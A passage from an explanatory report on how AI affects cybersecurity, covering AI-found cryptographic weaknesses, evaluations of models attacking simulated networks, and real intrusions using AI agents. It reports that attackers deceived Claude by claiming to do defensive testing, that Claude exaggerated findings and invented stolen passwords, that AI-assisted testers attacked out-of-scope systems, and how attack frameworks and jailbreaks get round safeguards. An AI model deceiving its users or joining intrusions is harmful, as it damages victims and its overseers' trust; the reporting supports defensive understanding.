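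Claude Mythos Preview found the symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea too early, and another made it work. The researcher in charge wasn't a specialist in lattices and mostly advised on how to organise the project.

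Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that an attacker can recover a key of size n by repeatedly finding the shortest step between points in a grid of only n/2 + 1 dimensions, which is 257 for HAWK-512. The number of steps this search takes grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent. For HAWK-256, a small test version, the estimate fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions are still impractical to attack.

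HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after the announcement, saying that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would make it uncompetitive with other lattice schemes. No deployed system had to change, but the withdrawal removes a compact option for the future. A HAWK-512 signature takes 555 bytes, whereas the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, needs 2,420.

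Anthropic also announced an attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that encrypts most internet traffic. The attack covers 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and is 200–800 times faster than earlier ones. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so it is not a practical threat. The cryptographer Matthew Green calls it a small increment in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026). He considers the HAWK result the important one because that scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard.

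The HAWK attack is also easier to check than the AES attack, because anyone can run it on the test version and see whether it recovers the key. Two Anthropic researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the AES attack, which nobody can run, was correct. Green sees this checking as the new bottleneck, since models produce convincing false results more readily than true ones.

### RSA-896, a faster computation

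RSA's designers published a list of large numbers in 1991 and challenged the public to factor them. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that it was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who also co-wrote the HAWK paper, factored an 896-bit one. An early Scientific American article, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, expressed doubt that Lu had used AI, but later accounts credit Cognition's agent, Devin.

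Neither record involved a new weakness in RSA. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. The standard formula for the best known factoring method gives a rough idea of what larger numbers would cost:

| Size of number | Work relative to RSA-896 | GPU time at the same efficiency |
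|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 years |
| 1,024 bits | About 30 times | About 900 years |
| 2,048 bits | About 35 billion times | About a trillion years |

A company with 10,000 suitable GPUs could therefore factor a 1,024-bit number in about a month, if memory and communication didn't slow it down. In November, Google DeepMind's agents and human cryptographers made attacks on 1,024-bit keys even cheaper (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

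Websites abandoned 1,024-bit keys more than a decade ago and now use at least 2,048 bits, according to *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* (McPherrin, 2026). The danger is to old equipment that still accepts 1,024-bit keys, such as a device that installs any update with a valid 1,024-bit signature.

### The curve seeds, a historical finding

Elliptic-curve cryptography does the same jobs as RSA with much shorter keys. NIST published its most widely used curves in 2000. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, explains that the designers derived them from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied. The NSA didn't say where the seeds came from, and some people suspected that it had tried seed after seed until one gave a curve that only it could break.

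The seeds for NIST's elliptic curves were rumoured to be hashes of English sentences, and the NSA employee who reportedly chose them died in 2023. Valsorda offered a bounty of about $12,000 for recovering the sentences, according to Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*.

In October 2026 an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find where the seeds for the ECDSA curves came from, as Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. An ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, had produced them, and Valsorda reproduced the result. This leaves far less room for a deliberate choice of seeds, so a backdoor is much less plausible. The curves themselves haven't changed, so no system became weaker or stronger. The finding also doesn't rule out a natural weakness in the curves.

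### The warning of December 2026

Such a weakness may now exist. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Neither company has named the affected schemes or published its methods.

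Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told operators to look for these curves specifically, but still accepts RSA and the larger P-384 curve for some uses. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the same algorithms. In Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advises readers to assume that the problem is broader and affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves.

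The public evidence suggests a weakness in older public-key cryptography but doesn't establish what kind. If Valsorda is right, the seeds are not the cause, because the list includes Curve25519, which its designer chose without any NSA seed. US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Several tools in this section depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, including the 256-bit signature scheme Ed25519 and many zero-knowledge proof systems. Someone who could forge a developer's signature could publish a malicious model that passed every check. The developer can prevent future forgeries by moving to a new scheme and telling users to reject the old key. Encrypted messages are harder to protect, because an eavesdropper can store them today and decrypt them later.

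In late November Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems about structured lattices, the family behind the replacements ML-DSA and ML-KEM (NIST's standard for exchanging keys). A panel of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of either standard, while known attacks that were already infeasible need far fewer. But the number of operations it needs grows more slowly than expected as one dimension of the lattice increases, and the panel expects the attack to be improved. The most efficient homomorphic encryption also uses structured lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which support the hardness assumption behind one of the undetectable-backdoor results.

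The panel, known as CIRG, recommends continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A model developer could sign each release with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions, and tell users to require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both schemes. The SLH-DSA signature adds at least 8 kilobytes, which is negligible for a 140-gigabyte model but a lot for an agent that signs thousands of short requests.

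## How well do AI models attack computer systems in tests?

The best AI models can take over a simulated company network without human help. Researchers measure such skills with isolated puzzles, simulated networks called cyber ranges, and trials that compare people with and without AI help.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzle | A model looks for a planted flaw and retrieves a hidden piece of text | Whether the model has a particular skill, such as taking a program apart | Whether it can link many steps into one attack |
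| Cyber range | A model attacks a simulated network | Whether it can plan and carry out a long attack alone | How it would do on a network unlike the simulation |
| Human trial | Researchers give AI help to randomly chosen participants and compare the two groups | How much the AI changes what people achieve | What people could achieve with a newer model |

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before and after their release.

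### Puzzles with a hidden flag

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security flaw. For example, the player might get the address of a small web shop with a faulty login page and have to find the flag in the administrator's account. A computer can check the answer, so researchers can run the same puzzle many times on many models.

AISI grades its puzzles by how much experience a human would need to solve them. Before April 2025, no model could solve any expert-level puzzle. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

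Puzzles are built with a flaw to find, but someone examining real software may spend weeks on a program without finding one. The security company Irregular therefore also tests models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

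Puzzles also stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests because both were close to the maximum. Harder tests later showed that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

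A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, which means the model should solve four out of five cyber tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

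To estimate a horizon, researchers run a model on many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent study, uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon at 50%, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, so a quoted horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

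In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If a horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year:

- every 8 months: 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times a year
- every 4.7 months: 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times a year

A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Two other estimates are close to the faster rate. The independent study found a doubling time of about 5 months, and software engineering data from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months.

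Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. The set contained six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the faster rate, but Mythos Preview appeared about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best attacker of its time.

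AISI couldn't tell whether the two models had started a faster trend or were a one-time jump. It also couldn't measure their horizons well, because its longest task takes 12 hours and estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails. The human times are rough, since experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and the rest are estimates. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new ones can be compared. This limit lowers the scores of recent models, which do better with more tokens.

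### The Last Ones

Even an expert puzzle tests one skill at a time, while an intruder has to find a way from machine to machine. To test whether models can do this, AISI built The Last Ones, a range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do so, it must explore the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, reverse-engineer programs and spread to other machines.

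*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the full attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. A model that doesn't finish the attack still gets credit for the steps it completed. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Its earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so the attack would probably take an expert two or three working days.

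| Model | Released | Token limit | Average steps | Full attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Spring 2026 | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

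The two Opus rows show the same model with different token budgets. The paper found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no technical skill to buy more tokens, and at 2026 prices a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

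Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate somewhere between 3 and 6 in ten could easily succeed 3 times in one set and 6 in another by chance. But the later version of Mythos Preview also improved on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version never completed it and got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

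These networks were easy to attack because their designers had planted flaws that led from one step of an attack to the next, nobody was defending them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### Zero Energy

AISI intended its next range, Zero Energy, to challenge models for longer. It spent five months building the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The designers did not plant a route through it, so a model had to find one they had missed.

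*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up from AISI's technical report. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. A model starts on a computer with common hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login. Its goal is to obtain the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research section, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

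AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

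The useful comparison for those five hours would be the time a team of human attackers needs on the same network. Some headlines instead compare them with the five months of building. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares an attacker with a builder.

The models' methods impressed AISI as much as their scores. Both models did what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this in its earlier ranges. This behavior weakens the objection that models only repeat attacks they have read about.

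Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network.

A mistake in the router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into any of the outward-facing machines. AISI treats the result as a measure of what an attacker could do from a foothold inside the network. It plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in the next version.

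The security software worked automatically, but no team was available to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine, and a good team might have done both in 15 hours.

*Some protections were missing.* AISI had turned off a Windows feature that shields stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The machines also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

*The safeguards were off.* AISI tested both models without the refusals and filters that apply to public users.

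The network was also small and had no cloud services, real employees or forgotten old equipment. It is hard to know whether this helped the models, because a larger company gives an intruder more to search through but also more mistakes to find.

The result still matters a great deal. Within eight months of the first completed attack on a network full of planted flaws, two models reliably compromised a network that experts had tried to make secure. Because the models had a head start, the test doesn't show whether they could gain initial access, but real intruders often get it with a stolen password or a phishing email.

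### Defenders, safeguards and budgets

A range with active defenders would answer the question that Zero Energy leaves open, but it is expensive to run, and its results are harder to interpret because a model's score depends partly on the defenders' skill. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, RAND, 2026) nevertheless argues that tests need active defenders, because passive targets are no longer difficult enough for models.

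Turning safeguards off is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, since someone who stole the model or successfully jailbroke it wouldn't face them. These tests are less useful for judging what ordinary customers could do. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky.

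Tests can also underestimate a model. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have improved them. Software can make a large difference. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the American consulting firm Booz Allen in which only Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network. When the firm added a cheap piece of software to run the models, the gap between them closed. A ranking of models tested without such software can therefore become outdated as soon as someone writes a better program to run a weaker model.

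### How far behind are open-weight models?

A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters or account checks. AISI estimates how soon open-weight models will match the best closed ones by taking a new open-weight model, finding the closed model that performs about as well, and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It did as well on AISI's puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

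How far a model lags behind the leading models depends on the model and the skill tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the puzzles. On The Last Ones, a long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading attacker even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. However, a run of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek cost an estimated $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2.

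Writing exploits was another weak point. In July, NIST published results for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 41 tasks, it never produced an exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

In July, AISI couldn't say whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had done so. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performed about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, the best closed model of June. Moonshot had published the model's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out.

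Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. These differences are too small to show that either model is better, but the results support describing the two as comparable. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so the testers didn't need to jailbreak or modify it.

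Neither model could break into Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September 2026, could. If open-weight models continue to lag by 4 to 7 months, one with that ability would appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC similarly expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed ones during 2027.

### What AI adds to human skill

Puzzles and ranges usually test a model working alone. Many attackers will instead work with a model, and they could do better or worse than the model would alone.

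RAND tested whether chatbots based on the leading models of August 2025 helped people solve capture-the-flag puzzles. The participants, who had up to eight hours, included novices and technical users, some with a background in security. AI help made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. The study could have missed a small benefit but probably would have detected a large one.

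Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same puzzles to Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the operator did little except deal with stalled processes. The agent could run commands and react to the results itself, whereas a chatbot's user had to understand its advice and carry it out.

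From this, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what most of their earlier participants could not. This is likely true for similar puzzles, but they didn't repeat the trial with novices. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another had left on the target, so a clean target might have taken longer.

A randomised comparison of people working with and without AI followed in November 2026. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses. They matched participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network. The AI group used Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Experts checked each reported weakness and scored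 its severity from 1 to 8.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| People who found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who attacked something outside the agreed scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that the other group missed, including a critical one. People who used the same AI tended to follow similar paths, which may explain why they overlooked some of the same weaknesses.

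Yu and colleagues also ran the AI by itself. It scored 76, more than the average person using AI, but never got into an internal machine. It found many weaknesses in the outer part of the network, while people working with the AI steered it towards targets further in. This was a single run of one model, and the Astra models later got deep into a network alone on Zero Energy, so future models may not need the steering that people provided in this experiment.

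The AI group had less control over what it targeted, with 505 attempts on machines or networks outside the agreed scope, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for 87% of these attempts, but most of the others in the AI group also went out of scope at least once. This would matter to a criminal only because extra scanning makes an intruder easier to notice, but an honest tester could end up breaking into a stranger's system.

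The benefit may not be the same size for other people. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 95% of respondents with testing experience had used language models for such work in the past year. People who have come to rely on AI may do worse without it than they did before they had it, which would make the benefit look larger. The trial's results also apply mostly to people with some relevant experience, while the greatest worry is about those with none.

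### Phishing experiments

Phishing works by deceiving people, so researchers can test it only by sending messages to people. The standard reference is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which describes an experiment in spear phishing, or phishing tailored to one person. An AI tool searched the web for information about each of 101 volunteers, then wrote each one an email suited to their interests.

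| Who wrote the email | People who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular: a generic phishing message | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI, with a person correcting it | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the true rates for AI and experts could differ by 20 percentage points or more. The gap between tailored and generic messages is too large to attribute to chance. Models from 2024 already appeared to match experts in this experiment, so the main advantage of AI may be its lower cost. An expert might spend half an hour researching one target, while a program can research thousands of people at once.

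Click rates depend heavily on the audience and the message. In 2025 the news agency Reuters worked with Heiding to send emails written by several chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That test included no human-written emails, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more persuasive. In a real attack, the victim still has to type in a password or open a file after clicking.

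## What have attackers done with AI in real intrusions?

In public cases, attackers have used AI mainly to prepare their attacks, especially to write malware. Since at least September 2025, some have also used AI agents to carry out much of the intrusion. In the autumn of 2026, two groups linked to China each used agents against hundreds of organisations. In November, Google described a system that it believes broke into websites without human direction.

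### How anyone knows

AISI can record every command a model sends in a cyber range, but nobody sees the whole of a real attack. Public knowledge comes from four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it misses | What its publisher stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that AI companies have caught and closed | Attackers who use another company's model or run an open-weight one, and often whether the attack worked | A reputation for vigilance, and indirect publicity for a capable model |
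| Code and servers that attackers left exposed | Careful attackers, and how much a person did by hand | Sales, if the publisher is a security company |
| Victims' logs | Which model sent the commands, or whether any did | Sales for the investigators, and a better excuse for the victim if the attacker seems formidable |
| Government statements | Attacks that nobody reported, and details that agencies hold back | Faster action by the organisations it warns |

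The companies that report these attacks sometimes have an obvious commercial interest. On the day Google reported the unattended break-ins, its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted a Gemini-based product for stopping automated attacks. This is a reason to read such reports carefully, but not to dismiss them, because the companies that sell protection also hold most of the data, and several competitors have reported attacks with the same tools.

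Code recovered from attacks can contain signs that a language model wrote part of it. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined LONGSTREAM, malware that it connects to suspected Russian attacks on Ukrainian organisations, and found 32 places where the program checks whether daylight saving time is in force, though it never uses the result. Google's analysts think the attackers used a language model to write this filler so that the malware would look like an ordinary administrative tool.

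Logs are harder to interpret, because a command looks the same whether a person or an AI issued it. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) therefore lists behaviour that suggests an AI agent, such as quick decisions, failed requests that are changed and resent almost at once, and immediate use of any password the intruder finds. Some attackers also leave the name of their software in the traffic. But an attacker can easily remove the name, and legitimate security testers use the same software, so a count based on these signs could be too low or too high.

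### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Unlike most reports on real attacks, the study by Guru and colleagues gives figures for many attackers at once. It covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about what each user had done. The results therefore describe attackers who used Claude, were caught, and whose activity was recorded in enough detail to study. Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity, extracted the separate actions, and matched each action to a technique in ATT&CK.

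| What the attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers wanted help with programming. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to spread from one machine to others. That doesn't mean Claude was bad at it, because an attacker has to get into a network before moving around inside it, and many of the account holders may never have got that far. Others may have done that step themselves or with a different model.

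Guru and colleagues also gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, which combines the threat the attacker poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, but this one adds them. For example, with invented numbers, an attacker who built working malware with Claude might score 0.8 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution, and 0 for impact because Anthropic knows of no victim. Multiplying these numbers gives 0, while adding them gives 1.7 out of a possible 3. The score therefore measures how much a case should worry defenders, not how likely the attack is to succeed.

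The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other activity was as strong an indicator of a high score. This may be partly because the scoring gives extra weight to some of the most harmful techniques, including lateral movement.

An attacker's apparent skill predicted the score poorly. After Guru and colleagues removed skill from the formula, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. Whether people used the chat window or Claude Code, as 80% did, also made no difference to the score.

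The share of attackers who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

The share of riskier attackers rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, so their ratio to less risky attackers rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. For better detection alone to explain this, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier attackers, relative to the rest. That is a large improvement for one year, but not impossible for a company that was looking for these attackers. The models also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, an attacker who made the same request in both halves might have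 scored higher in the second.

Changes in what attackers asked for give some independent evidence that they moved towards riskier work. Between the two halves, the use of Claude to list the user accounts in a network rose by 8.9%, and its use to automate the copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing capabilities fell by 12%, and for phishing by 8.6%. The activities that grew are mostly ones for an attacker who is already inside a network. These changes are modest, and better detection could explain some of them. Attackers probably did move towards riskier work, but the study can't establish by how much.

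Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a sample chosen for its detail can't show that.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed the best-known case in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

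The group ran Claude Code on a computer with ordinary open-source security-testing tools and connected it to them through the Model Context Protocol, so that Claude could run the tools itself. According to Anthropic's original report, the attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, but the list of techniques it used doesn't explain the score. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques, and several low-risk attackers used more. They attributed the difference in risk to the software GTG-1002 had built around the model, which let it link one stage of the attack to the next.

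Other specialists were sceptical. Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so nobody outside the company could look for the same intruder or check the account. In Ars Technica that month, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that the models had worked so well for the attackers, given how often they frustrate honest users.

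Anthropic's own report partly supports Tentler. It says Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which the company described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The claim that AI did 80–90% of the work is the hardest to assess, because it depends on how one measures work. If an agent sends 5,000 requests and a person makes five decisions, the agent's share of the actions is 99.9%, even if the attack would have failed without those decisions. The broader claim, that an agent can carry out most stages of an intrusion, has become much easier to believe since then, because other companies have found attackers using different models in the same way and the Astra models have broken into Zero Energy without help.

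### A zero-day that AI probably helped to find

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Several well-known criminals were planning together to use it against many victims at once. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, which may have prevented the attack.

The flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web page. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip two-factor authentication, the second check at login. The developer had written an exception to this check that trusted something it shouldn't have. A fuzzer would probably have missed the flaw, because using the exception doesn't crash the program. A language model can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the check.

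Google's analysts had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model, and didn't believe the criminals had used Gemini. They inferred the use of AI from the style of the exploit, a short Python program. It had many explanatory notes, detailed help menus and textbook formatting, which few criminals bother with. It also gave the flaw a severity score that the analysts believe the model made up.

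This is good evidence that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have discovered the exception and then asked a model for a neat script to exploit it. Google's analysts have high confidence that AI supported both steps. The kind of flaw fits that view, but the notes and menus can't confirm it.

The same report describes much heavier use of models by APT45, a group linked to North Korea. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check whether published exploits worked. Without AI, managing so many exploits would have been impractical.

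Other attackers have built malware that calls on a model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, which targets Android phones, sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the victim's screen. Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe, and the malware carries out the gesture. Conventional phone malware relies much more on a person for this kind of control. Using Gemini also made the attackers dependent on Google, which disabled the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTSPY.

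ITPro describes a case from Google's September report in which a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a group of AI agents. With a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and some prepared instructions, the criminal planned, built and carried out a large-scale campaign to steal passwords in less than six hours. But Google said at the time that it hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

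### ARTEX and other attack frameworks

GTG-1002 had to build its own software to make a model carry out attacks, but by the summer of 2026 attackers could download such software. ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool, came out in July, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CISA calls ARTEX an agentic offensive framework, along with Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI.

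Such a framework has a planner as well as tools. A person sets a goal, such as getting administrator access to a company's cloud account. The planner divides the goal into steps and assigns them to other agents, which run the tools and report back. If one route fails, the planner tries another, and it can pursue many targets at once. Legitimate security testers also want these capabilities, which is why the software was public.

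Taking ARTEX down had little effect. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to spread. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels publicly visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so this isn't a count of attackers.

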